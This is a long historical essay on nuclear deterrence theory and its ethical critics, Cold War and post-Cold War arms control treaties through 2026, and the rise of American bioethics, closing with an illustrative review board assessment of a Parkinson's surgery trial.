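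Civilian theorists also knew less about the war plans than they supposed. By the 1960s many of them thought that attacking the enemy's nuclear forces, known as counterforce, was destabilising, and political leaders said similar things. Researchers later found from declassified documents that the military had never stopped planning such attacks. The first unified American war plan, finished in 1960, gave the president little choice but a huge strike on the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe together. It was little like the careful signalling and bargaining the theorists had in mind.

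Li (2016) argues that the methods the strategist William Kaufmann learned at RAND strengthened his belief that neither superpower could sensibly fight a nuclear war. When Kaufmann moved to the Pentagon, he found that the question was more complicated.

Deterrence theory contained a contradiction. Keeping the superpowers from attacking each other required that a nuclear first strike be suicidal. But NATO also threatened to use nuclear weapons first to protect Western Europe from the larger Soviet army, and that threat had to be believable. Betts judges that nobody found a consistently rational way to meet both requirements.

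People at RAND thought about moral questions, but these had little effect on the work. In December 1951 Brodie and three colleagues began a secret study of the hydrogen bomb. They drew circles on maps to show the areas destroyed and calculated that 55 bombs could wipe out the fifty largest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people. When they tried to target industry while sparing civilians, they still estimated ten or eleven million deaths. Jim Lipp, who was studying the bomb's use on European battlefields, estimated nearly two million deaths even under the best conditions, and he left the project after three weeks.

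The other three agreed that the United States should build the bomb. According to American Heritage, they hardly discussed the question, because they assumed that the Soviet Union could build one too. Brodie decided that bombing Soviet cities made no sense, but his reason was that the Soviet Union would destroy American cities in return. Only two years earlier, the General Advisory Committee had considered whether the weapon was evil. The RAND analysts kept their horror private and had no professional reason to write it down.

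### Nuclear ethics outside the field

Philosophers and theologians took up the question instead. Most started from the just-war tradition, which forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and requires that the harm done in war be proportionate to the good. In 1956 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe opposed an honorary Oxford degree for Truman, arguing that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder.

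Deterrence raised a harder problem, because a government might threaten cities so that it never had to attack them. Anscombe's approach suggests that if an act would be wrong, it is also wrong to intend it conditionally. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in 1978 that a person could be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out, if forming it was the best way to prevent a catastrophe. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), thought that threatening whole populations was immoral, but that states could do it for now because the danger was so great, and that they had a duty to look for an alternative. Paul Ramsey, a Protestant theologian, proposed aiming only at military targets, and thought that the prospect of unavoidable civilian deaths nearby might be enough to deter an enemy.

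The most prominent intervention came from the Catholic bishops of the United States, who consulted serving and former officials and in May 1983 voted 238 to 9 for a pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*. The letter condemns attacks on cities, even in retaliation, and finds no situation in which starting a nuclear war would be justified. It accepts deterrence only under strict conditions, as a step towards disarmament. The Reagan administration had assured the bishops that the United States did not target Soviet civilians "as such". The bishops replied that so many military targets lay near cities that striking them could still kill a morally unacceptable number of civilians.

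These writers made officials explain themselves in moral terms, which the strategists had usually not done. But the writers had no formal role in the decisions. No ethics committee reviewed the target list, and the Air Force could ignore theologians without consequence.

### Why no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945

Brodie's successors credit deterrence for the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945. Deterrence explains well why the United States and the Soviet Union avoided fighting each other directly, even in crises over Berlin and Cuba. It is a much weaker explanation of their restraint against opponents that could not retaliate in kind. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan without using them. Fear of a wider war may account for some of this restraint, but probably not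 all of it.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald offers a moral explanation in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). She compared American decisions about Japan, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, and found that leaders increasingly regarded nuclear weapons as unacceptable as well as risky. On this view, the outsiders who condemned the bomb helped create a moral restraint that the strategists' theories had left out. Sceptics reply that the same leaders also had practical reasons for restraint, such as a shortage of suitable targets and a wish to avoid setting a precedent. Public opposition to using nuclear weapons is also weaker than the word "taboo" implies. In a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, more than half of the American respondents approved of a nuclear strike expected to kill 100,000 Iranian civilians if it would spare 20,000 American soldiers. Leaders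 may feel the taboo more strongly than voters do, but this is hard to check.

Avoiding nuclear war has also depended partly on luck. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped warning charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire, and a fellow officer talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false. Defenders of deterrence can point out that Petrov and the submarine officer had every reason to be careful. But no theory of deterrence guarantees that a cautious officer will be present, as one happened to be in both cases.

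The 81 years without nuclear war since 1945 are too short a record to rule out that the system was quite dangerous all along. If the risk of nuclear use had been a steady 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding it for that long would have been about 44 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, the chance would still have been about 8 per cent. Deterrence and the taboo probably both reduced deliberate use, but neither gives much reason to think that accidents were unlikely.

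### Did the strategists shape policy?

Historians disagree about how much the strategists influenced the government. Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) presents them as the people who taught the government how to think about the bomb. Bruce Kuklick, in *Blind Oracles* (2006), argues that officials mostly used their ideas to justify decisions made for other reasons.

The evidence supports each of them on different points. The strategists clearly influenced how the United States based and protected its weapons, and Robert McNamara, secretary of defence from 1961, hired RAND analysts to reshape the Pentagon's budget. The strategists had much less influence on targeting. Their patrons could also draw different lessons from their work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* shows that in 1959 an Air Force journal endorsed Wohlstetter's warning and concluded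 that American strength had to be "overwhelming — not marginal". Wohlstetter and his colleagues had insisted that the size of an unprotected force did not matter.

Brodie himself became a critic and left RAND in 1966, appalled by what he called an "astonishing lack of political sense" among the economists who had become leading strategists. Vietnam soon damaged the field's reputation further. Betts concedes that strategists had concentrated on the least likely kind of war and were late to study the most likely.

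He still thinks universities should keep it. How a war can be fought affects whether leaders start it, so scholars who study only its causes and consequences will miss part of the explanation. Great-power conflict may also return, and expertise takes time to rebuild. Above all, somebody has to decide what forces to buy and when to use them. If no civilians understand military affairs, either ignorant civilians will make those choices or officers will make them alone.

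Betts makes a persuasive case for civilian expertise, and the basing study supports it, since outsiders noticed a weakness that many officers were reluctant to see. His case is a weaker answer to the bishops, because he wants strategists to work out which forces would achieve the objectives that elected officials set, and they can do that well without asking whether those objectives justify threatening a city.

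## The arms control community and its treaties, 1957–2026

In the late 1950s some of the strategists began to ask whether the two superpowers could agree on measures to make nuclear war less likely. Physicists who had kept in touch with Soviet colleagues were asking much the same question, and the two groups formed the core of the arms control community.

### Pugwash and the disarmament talks

In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others called on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist, paid for the first meeting and hosted it in July 1957 in Pugwash, the Canadian village where he was born. Twenty-two people came, including Americans and Russians. The Pugwash Conferences that followed were private, and participants spoke for themselves. A Soviet physicist needed his government's permission to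 attend, but he could try out an idea there without committing his government to it.

Many of these scientists wanted disarmament, and both superpowers officially did too. But each government arranged the steps in its disarmament plans so that the other would refuse them, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019). The journalist Saville Davis, quoted in *The emergence of cooperation*, called this a "tradition of the white lie". American officials professed to support disarmament to please the public, while people who thought it undesirable or impractical made the policy.

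Technical talks did little better. In 1958 experts from East and West met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent a surprise attack. The Western delegates often expected to persuade the Eastern ones by logical argument, but the two sides could not even agree on what they were there to discuss.

### The 1960 Daedalus issue and the new theory

People who met around Boston to discuss arms limitation found hardly anything to read on the subject. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who advised President Eisenhower, thought this was because very few people had done any serious work on it. He did not blame secrecy, since military information leaked into the newspapers all the time.

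Gerald Holton, a Harvard physicist, edited *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, and devoted its autumn 1960 issue, *Arms Control*, to the subject. The Johnson Foundation of Racine, Wisconsin, paid for the issue and for a closed conference that May, where most of the authors discussed their drafts with about forty other people. The authors included Thomas Schelling, Henry Kissinger, Senator Hubert Humphrey and Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed hardest for the hydrogen bomb. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm argued for unilateral disarmament. Holton chose only authors who could represent American points of view, partly because the US Senate would have to accept any treaty. An enlarged edition of 20,000 copies sold out, which was highly unusual for such a specialised book.

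That summer many of the same people took part in a longer study in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Schelling and Morton Halperin, a political scientist, drew its ideas together in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They began from the premise that a country's military relationship with a potential enemy is "not one of pure conflict and opposition", since both sides would lose from a war that neither wanted. They therefore gave arms control three aims: to avoid such a war, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war came.

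An arms controller, unlike a disarmer, might therefore welcome a larger force if it was safer from attack, such as missiles on submarines instead of bombers on open airfields. Arms control also does not require a treaty. A government that puts locks on its own weapons makes its rival safer too, and two governments can each hold back for as long as the other does. Schelling and Halperin proposed no final goal, because people could not unlearn how to destroy themselves.

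The Australian scholar Hedley Bull, working in London, reached similar conclusions in *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961), a book for the new Institute for Strategic Studies. He argued that states arm themselves mainly because they are already in conflict, so disarmament alone would not bring peace. He also expected less of arms control than some of the Americans did. He later wrote that arms control dealt with peace and security, and that it would be foolish to "saddle it with responsibility for every dimension" of world order.

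Jervis's *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991) reduced arms control theory to two postulates: hostile states almost always share important interests in military policy, and arms control has the same goals as a sensible defence policy. Both ideas were surprising in the 1950s. Even cold warriors could accept that the superpowers shared some interests, but few people looked for them in military policy, where the conflict seemed greatest. The second postulate also had a practical advantage, because it let arms controllers offer to help the Pentagon do its job rather than challenge its jurisdiction as disarmers did.

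The theory implied that if a war could start because each side feared a surprise attack, the United States should want Soviet missiles to be safe from American ones. Jervis notes that the early writers rarely said this openly. Many officers found the idea odd, since it suggested that they should not aim at Soviet missiles and perhaps should not defend American cities.

Whether the officers were wrong depends on how wars start. If two frightened states can stumble into war, as many people believed happened in 1914, each should reassure the other. If wars start because nobody stands up to an aggressor, as in 1939, reassurance is dangerous. Schelling wrote about both dangers, stressing reassurance in his work on arms control and firmness in his work on deterrence. Reassurance and firmness conflicted over NATO's threat to use nuclear weapons first, because the threat was less believable when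 Soviet missiles were safe from attack.

Schelling's answer was what he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". The United States did not have to convince anyone that it would deliberately start a nuclear war over Berlin, because any fighting there might get out of control. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet officer in Cuba shot down an American spy plane against Moscow's wishes, which helped convince President Kennedy that he had to end the crisis quickly. This is a plausible account of why both sides were careful, but it also means that NATO's security depended on the kind of accident that arms control was meant to prevent.

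### Adler's account of how the ideas spread

The political scientist Emanuel Adler treated the arms controllers as an example of an epistemic community, the kind of expert network that Haas described. Leaders had no experience of nuclear war, so they relied on experts' models. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler argues that one national group of experts developed the ideas and the American government selected some of them. These then spread to the Soviet Union and, he argues, became part of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.

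The community was never very united. Civilian strategists, many of them economists and mathematicians with links to RAND, wanted to make deterrence safer. The natural scientists had often worked in wartime weapons laboratories and then advised the government, and many of them would have preferred disarmament but accepted arms control as a temporary measure. These factions stayed together because they had common opponents, above all people who thought the United States could fight and win a nuclear war. Adler concludes that an epistemic community can succeed with much less coherence than one might expect.

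The scientists gained a foothold in Washington after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and Eisenhower set up a science advisory committee in the White House. Wiesner had just worked on a secret study of civil defence and nuclear forces, which convinced him that no defence could protect the American people in a nuclear war. Kennedy later appointed Wiesner as his science adviser. In 1961 Kennedy also created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which gave arms controllers a permanent place in government. In 1963 the superpowers set up the hotline, a direct link between their leaders that Schelling had promoted.

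Missile defence became the main test of the theory. Arms controllers saw two problems with anti-ballistic missiles, which are interceptors that destroy incoming warheads. A country with a partial shield might strike first and then use the shield against the few missiles its victim had left. A rival who feared this would build more missiles to overwhelm the shield, so both countries would spend a great deal and end up no safer. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, called this an "action-reaction phenomenon".

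Soviet leaders disagreed at first. They were building interceptors around Moscow, and in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson and McNamara that defending one's country was moral. But Soviet scientists had been hearing the American argument for several years. At a Pugwash meeting in India in early 1964, the engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on how missile defence would affect the arms race. A smaller Soviet-American group under Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, met regularly from 1965. When formal talks on strategic weapons began in 1969, the Soviet government was willing to limit missile defences, and the 1972 treaty did so.

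The order of events fits Adler's account, but it does not prove that the arms controllers changed Soviet minds. Soviet military doctrine was already changing in the mid-1960s. Adler himself lists other reasons for Moscow to sign, including fear of American technology, a wish to have its new equality recognised, and the hope of saving money for the civilian economy. The conversations probably made it easier for Soviet officials to believe that a limit on defences was not an American trick, but it is harder to show that they would have refused a limit without those conversations.

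### Power and domestic politics

The American side is better documented, and the American officials who made the treaty wanted different things from it. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three purposes, each based on a view of what causes war. People who blame arms industries and militarism want disarmament. People who blame certain weapons want stability, as Schelling, Halperin and Bull did. People who blame aggressive states want advantage, meaning limits that bind the aggressor more tightly than anyone else.

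President Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union and believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better missile defence than the Soviets could build. In 1969 they proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen sites. The secretary of state and the head of the arms control agency wanted to stop all construction of missile defences. In August 1969 funding for Safeguard's first phase passed the Senate only with the vice president's casting vote.

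After that vote, Congress seemed willing to pay for only two sites, so Laird and Packard now preferred a treaty that held the Soviet Union to the same low number. The American government proposed strict limits in April 1970, backed by officials who supported them for different reasons. When Congress later seemed willing to fund four sites, the Pentagon asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. The Soviet negotiators refused. The final treaty allowed each country two sites, which they later cut to one.

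Laird and Packard got some of what they wanted. The treaty allowed research on new kinds of defence and some testing, and it let either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Supporters of stability thought they had won a permanent ban on a dangerous technology, but supporters of advantage expected the ban to be temporary. The United States used the withdrawal clause to leave the treaty in 2002.

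The historian James Cameron (2020) argues more broadly in *What History Can Teach* that the search for stability does not explain the treaties, and that the superpowers used arms control to contain threats to their own dominance. The 1963 test ban made it much harder for West Germany, which Moscow feared above all, to develop a bomb. China's first nuclear test in 1964 persuaded Washington that even a poor country could build a bomb. Fear that India would be next helped push the superpowers towards the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. By 1971 Nixon had made little progress in Vietnam and needed a success to show voters. He defended the 1972 agreements to Congress in the arms controllers' language, but privately regretted that the public would not support more weapons.

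Cameron explains the timing of the treaties better than Adler does. But governments facing the same pressures could have agreed on many other things, and it would be strange for them to ban defending their own cities unless somebody had first explained why that might help. The senators who nearly defeated Safeguard had also heard scientists testify against it. Herman Kahn, a strategist who supported missile defence, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who usually spoke publicly on such matters were opposed. The arms controllers may therefore have had as much influence through Congress as through the officials they advised.

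### The record in numbers

| Agreement | Main limit | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | No nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water | Still in force |
| NPT, 1968 | Only five recognised states may have nuclear weapons | Still in force, with 191 parties |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Two missile defence sites each, later one | United States withdrew in 2002 |
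| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Freeze on numbers of missile launchers | Expired in 1977 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 strategic warheads each, under agreed counting rules | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each | Expired in February 2026 |

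The test ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, although France continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. It did little to slow weapons development. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. A complete ban, agreed in 1996, has never entered into force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. Even so, North Korea was the only country known to have tested a weapon between 1999 and 2025.

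Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than people feared. In 1963 Kennedy thought 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. McNamara's forecast was closer. He named eight countries that might soon build nuclear weapons. China, India, Israel and South Africa did, though South Africa later dismantled its bombs. West Germany, Japan, Australia and Sweden did not. He missed Pakistan and North Korea.

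The NPT probably helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, because it gave governments a way to renounce the bomb together and let inspectors check civilian nuclear plants. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined and then left. The United States also promised to protect many of the countries that could most easily have built a bomb, and it pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons programmes, so no one can separate the treaty's effect from that of the alliances.

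The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, according to the Federation of American Scientists, counting retired weapons that awaited dismantling. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put it at 12,241 in January 2025, a fall of more than four-fifths. Treaties account for only some of this decline. In 1991 presidents Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through matching announcements, much as Schelling and Halperin had suggested rivals might. Jervis, writing as the reductions were beginning, thought political change inside the Soviet Union had done more for arms control than clever ideas, new technology or shifts in power. The large reductions came after three decades of theory and within a few years of Gorbachev's reforms, which suggests he was right.

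The experts made their clearest contribution in verification. The 1946 consultants had rejected inspection as the main safeguard because inspectors could not tell what a nuclear plant was really for. Later negotiators chose the easier task of counting missiles and launchers, which are large and have no civilian use. The 1972 agreements relied on satellites for verification. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while each other's inspectors watched. New START allowed each country 18 inspections a year, during which inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. American and Russian teams carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in 2020, and the inspections never resumed.

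### Three criticisms

Schelling became one of the critics. In 1985 he complained that arms control had "gone off the tracks" since 1972, because negotiators argued about numbers of weapons and neglected the features that make a first strike tempting, such as accuracy and the number of warheads available for each target. The Interim Agreement, for example, limited launchers but not the warheads on each missile, and the Nixon administration expected to have around 3,200 separately targetable warheads by the time the agreement expired. The arithmetic of a first strike shows that putting several warheads on each missile can make a balanced pair of forces much less stable.

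Cameron replies that American leaders deliberately left themselves free to improve their weapons. They wanted a technical lead to reassure allies, who might otherwise build their own bombs, and to win over conservatives at home. This is a good explanation of what happened, but Schelling's complaint stands, because a weapon that reassures an ally can still make a crisis more dangerous.

Disarmers make the more basic objection that arms control made nuclear arsenals respectable. The NPT obliges its members to pursue negotiations on disarmament but sets no deadline. One historian whom Cameron cites found that the wording served partly to soften the "second-class" status of countries that gave up the bomb. After decades of waiting, 122 states voted in 2017 for a treaty banning nuclear weapons outright. It took effect in 2021, and more than 70 states have joined.

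None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the ban, so it has not removed any warheads. Its supporters hope that it will gradually make nuclear weapons shameful to own. Bull anticipated their complaint in 1976, when he observed that the superpowers' agreements served their shared interest in keeping the existing distribution of power.

The third charge comes from the opposite side, from hawks in the United States, who have long said that arms control restrains only the countries that obey it. They have some good examples. The Soviet Union built a large radar in Siberia that broke the ABM Treaty, as it admitted in 1989, and it ran a secret germ weapons programme after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The United States left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, and China, which was not bound by the treaty, had built many missiles of the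 type it banned.

The hawks' case is weaker where it relies on unequal numbers. Senator Henry Jackson objected that the Interim Agreement let the Soviet Union keep 1,618 land-based missile launchers against about 1,050 American ones, but the United States had more warheads and more bombers. Maurer also shows that American officials were just as keen to limit only the other side's weapons.

### The treaties in 2026

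New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia had already used the one extension it allowed, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits. Vladimir Putin offered to keep to them for another year. According to *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), American and Russian negotiators reportedly made a handshake agreement to observe the limits for six months while they discussed a new treaty.

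Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, had little confidence in the handshake because, without inspections or agreed definitions, either country could deploy submarines with more warheads on their missiles without the other knowing. By his count, which includes the ABM Treaty, the United States and Russia have no bilateral arms limits for the first time since the early 1970s. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, points out that limits on offensive weapons had already lapsed once, because the United States never ratified the successor to the Interim Agreement.

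The NPT's five-yearly review conference failed on 22 May 2026, for the third time in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites. The 2022 conference broke down over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant, and the 2015 one over a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction.

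So none of the three conferences failed directly over the pace of disarmament, but by the end the draft contained little about disarmament left to reject. The five recognised nuclear states, which agreed on almost nothing else, worked together to remove specific commitments from it. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the passages that were removed or weakened, including those on a successor to New START, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and a halt to making material for bombs. The negotiators also dropped a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control. The treaty's legal obligations still apply, and its members will next review it in 2031.

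At the same conference China rejected an American proposal for talks among several nuclear powers. Its delegate called the proposal an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift its responsibilities onto others, and said China had "no interest" in it. Seven months later China had agreed to something similar. On 19 November Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met beside an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen and issued a joint statement, the White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The National published the full text as *'Nuclear war cannot be won'* (2026), a headline that echoes a sentence Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on in 1985. The three countries are now due to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

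Risk reduction usually means measures such as hotlines and advance notice of missile tests. These serve the first of Schelling and Halperin's aims, avoiding a war that nobody wants, and governments can adopt them without letting inspectors in. They don't limit the size of arsenals, though, and SIPRI estimates that China's grew from about 500 warheads to 600 in 2024.

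## How bioethics became a profession, 1966–1983

The philosophers and theologians who questioned nuclear deterrence had no official part in decisions about it, but people with similar training gained an official role in medicine. Bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, barely existed as an occupation in the United States in 1966. By 1983 it had research institutes and a standard textbook, two national commissions had examined its questions, and its principles underlay the federal rules for research on human beings.

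### Beecher and Tuskegee

In June 1966 Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist, published "Ethics and Clinical Research" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He described 22 experiments at prominent institutions in which he thought investigators had risked people's health or lives, often without asking them. Some had withheld treatment from patients with typhoid or rheumatic fever. Others had infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis, or injected live cancer cells into people who did not know what they were getting. Beecher thought the best safeguard was a conscientious investigator, so he did not ask for ethicists to step in. His own conduct weakened his case. According to Harvard Magazine's *Brief life of Henry Knowles Beecher, anesthetist and late-blooming ethicist* (2017), he took part in CIA-sponsored experiments in the 1950s that exposed unknowing subjects to dangerous drugs,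 and he never publicly acknowledged it.

In July 1972 the journalist Jean Heller revealed a worse case. Since 1932 the US Public Health Service had been watching what untreated syphilis did to about 400 poor Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. The men received free meals, medical examinations and burial insurance, as *Evolution of informed consent in research* recounts, but nobody told them about penicillin, which doctors knew by the mid-1940s was effective. *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* points out that the researchers published updates in medical journals, so other doctors could read about the study for decades, but they did not stop it.

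The dates only partly support bioethicists' common account of their field as a response to these scandals. In February 1966, four months before Beecher's article, the Surgeon General asked hospitals and universities to set up review committees, and the first two bioethics institutes opened before the Tuskegee story broke. The historian M. L. Tina Stevens (2014), in *The History of Bioethics*, therefore warns against assuming that the scandals created the field. The scandals explain why Congress acted, but Congress could have left the problem to doctors or lawyers.

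### Theologians and geneticists

Some biologists had been asking for outside advice since the early 1960s, with the physicists' experience of nuclear energy in mind. At a conference in Ohio in 1963, the geneticist Guido Pontecorvo said scientists had learned from that experience that they had a duty to tell society what their work might lead to. Other geneticists already had plans to improve the species. Hermann Muller, a Nobel laureate, wanted couples to use sperm from outstanding donors.

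Theologians joined the debate because they regarded the purpose of human life as their subject. Paul Ramsey, who had also written about nuclear targeting, objected in *Fabricated Man* (1970) that researchers could not learn to make children in new ways without experimenting on children who had never agreed to the risk. Joseph Fletcher, another theologian, thought that planning reproduction was more human than leaving it to chance. They disagreed about almost everything else, but both thought the argument was about what kind of people human beings should try to become.

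The sociologist John Evans calls this a "thick" debate, meaning one about which ends a society should pursue. In a "thin" debate, the participants take the ends as settled and discuss whether some means will serve them. For example, it is a thick question whether parents should choose their children's traits at all, while whether a particular method is safe and whether the patient has consented are thin ones.

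### The first institutes and their funding

The philosopher Daniel Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin founded what became the Hastings Center in New York in 1969. They turned down university affiliation and, at first, corporate money, so their first funding was a loan from Callahan's mother. The Rockefeller Foundation, the National Endowment for the Humanities and others later gave grants, and by 1977 the center's annual budget was $1 million. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened at Georgetown University in 1971.

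Van Rensselaer Potter, a cancer researcher, used "bioethics" broadly, for the ethics of human survival within the natural environment. The Kennedy Institute used it for moral problems in medicine and medical research, and that narrower meaning became standard. It gave the new field a manageable subject and made hospitals a natural employer, but it left pollution and weapons to others.

Funders also influenced the Hastings Center's work. In 1971 a contact at the federal health department told its staff that administrators would have little interest in analysis that did not help resolve problems. In 1975 the NIH refused to renew a grant for work on genetic technologies. Its reasons included an "antitechnological" bias in the application and the lack of guidelines for agencies that ran genetic screening. The Center did write guidelines for mass screening, but it declined to join Black groups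 when they sued to stop compulsory sickle-cell testing of schoolchildren. Stevens concludes that grants, together with the founders' wish to look non-ideological, encouraged the Center to advise on how to use a technology rather than challenge the technology itself.

### The National Research Act

In 1968 senators held hearings on a proposed commission on health science and society, which would have covered organ transplants, behaviour control and genetic engineering. Surgeons, geneticists and psychiatrists testified against it. After the Tuskegee syphilis study became public, Congress created a narrower body. President Nixon signed the law in July 1974, the same month that Berg and colleagues published their warning about recombinant DNA.

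The U.S. National Research Act (1974) set up a temporary commission of eleven people, exactly five of whom had to have done research on human subjects. The other six appointees were three lawyers, two ethicists and Dorothy Height, the president of the National Council of Negro Women. The commission's main task was to "identify the basic ethical principles" for research on human beings and write guidelines for applying them. The health secretary had to publish each recommendation and decide within 180 days whether to adopt it. The law also required any institution that applied for a federal health grant for research on people to have an Institutional Review Board, a committee that would examine each study in advance.

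Jay Katz, a law professor who had wanted a permanent national board, called its rejection a "subterfuge". He suspected that senators wanted to avoid an open debate about when, if ever, researchers may use poorly informed people for society's benefit.

### How thin argument displaced thick argument

In *Playing God?*, Evans (2002) traced who cited whom in the literature on human genetic engineering and explained the change as a contest over jurisdiction. The theologians were alarming the public, and legislators were considering limits on research. Geneticists responded by talking less about improving the species and more about curing disease, which hardly anyone opposed. They also argued for advisory commissions, which they saw as less dangerous than a vote in Congress on what genetics was for.

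The commissions then changed the audience for moral argument. Theologians in the 1960s had written to persuade the public, but commissioners in 1975 wrote for civil servants who had to turn their advice into regulations. *A Critical History of Bioethics* (Evans, 2022) explains that an unelected official could not defend a rule by appealing to Catholic or Methodist doctrine, or to private conviction. A short list of values that all citizens supposedly shared let the official appear to be following rules, and weighing one value against another made decisions look almost calculable. Scientists and doctors could accept the list too, because doing good and avoiding harm were already the basis of medical ethics.

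Theologians who wanted to argue about ends had little to contribute to this task, and many left. An early summary of Evans's research, the Louisville Institute's *Playing God?*, attributes the change to a shift in the source of money and legitimacy from the voluntary sector to the state. Some theologians stayed and learned the new language. Both ethicists on the 1974 commission had theological training, and one, Albert Jonsen, later wrote that the commission's principles gave policymakers the "clear and simple statement" they needed.

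This account explains the kind of argument better than it explains the demand for ethicists. The historian David Rothman describes the same years as a revolt against doctors. In 1966 physicians had a monopoly over medical ethics, and less than a decade later lay people made up most of a national commission. Civil rights campaigns and the new patients' rights movement had made people suspicious of professional discretion. The two accounts fit together fairly well, since distrust of doctors created a demand for outsiders, and officials' needs favoured a certain kind of outsider.

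### The Belmont principles

The commissioners spent four days in February 1976 at the Belmont conference centre near Baltimore, and finished their statement, *The Belmont Report*, in 1978. It sets out three principles, which the commissioners described as "among those generally accepted in our cultural tradition". Respect for persons means treating people as able to make their own choices, and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means doing no harm, and making benefits as large and harms as small as possible. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it.

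Each principle leads to a practical requirement: informed consent, an assessment of risks and benefits, and fair selection of subjects. The commissioners admitted that the principles would not settle every case beyond dispute. In 1979 Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which separated "do no harm" from beneficence to make four principles and applied them to all of medicine. Critics call the approach "principlism".

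### How a review board decides

Suppose university researchers want to treat Parkinson's disease by injecting patients' brains with nerve cells grown from stem cells. They plan to operate on 40 people. Twenty will receive the cells, and 20 will have sham surgery, in which the surgeon drills into the skull but injects nothing. Neither the patients nor the neurologists who score their movements will know who received the cells. The plan goes to the university's review board. Federal rules require the board to have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the university.

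The board first checks that the operation is research. It clearly is, because it tests a hypothesis, even though it may also help the patient. Members then ask whether the study needs human subjects yet, or whether animal experiments could still answer the question. They also check that the design can produce a reliable answer, since otherwise the study would expose people to danger for nothing.

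The risks include bleeding, infection and tumours. In an American trial of transplanted fetal cells, published in 2001, about 15 per cent of recipients developed uncontrolled movements. The board might therefore tell the researchers to treat a few patients and wait for results before continuing. The sham group is harder to justify because its members face surgery with no prospect of direct benefit. The board could require the surgeon to drill only partway through the skull, and ask the researchers to offer these patients the real operation later if it works.

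The board next considers consent. Under the Belmont guidelines, researchers may withhold information only if the study depends on it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and they have an adequate plan for telling subjects afterwards where appropriate. They can therefore hide who received the cells, but they must tell every patient in advance that the surgery may be a sham. Parkinson's disease can affect thinking, so the board might ask for a short test of whether each patient has understood. It might also want someone other than the patient's own neurologist to ask for consent, because people find it hard to refuse a doctor they depend on.

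Finally, the board looks at recruitment. If the researchers plan to recruit most of their subjects at a clinic for poor patients, but only people with good insurance could probably afford the treatment, the board should object. It would probably return this plan with a list of changes and approve a revised version. It can also reject a study, and the university cannot overrule that decision.

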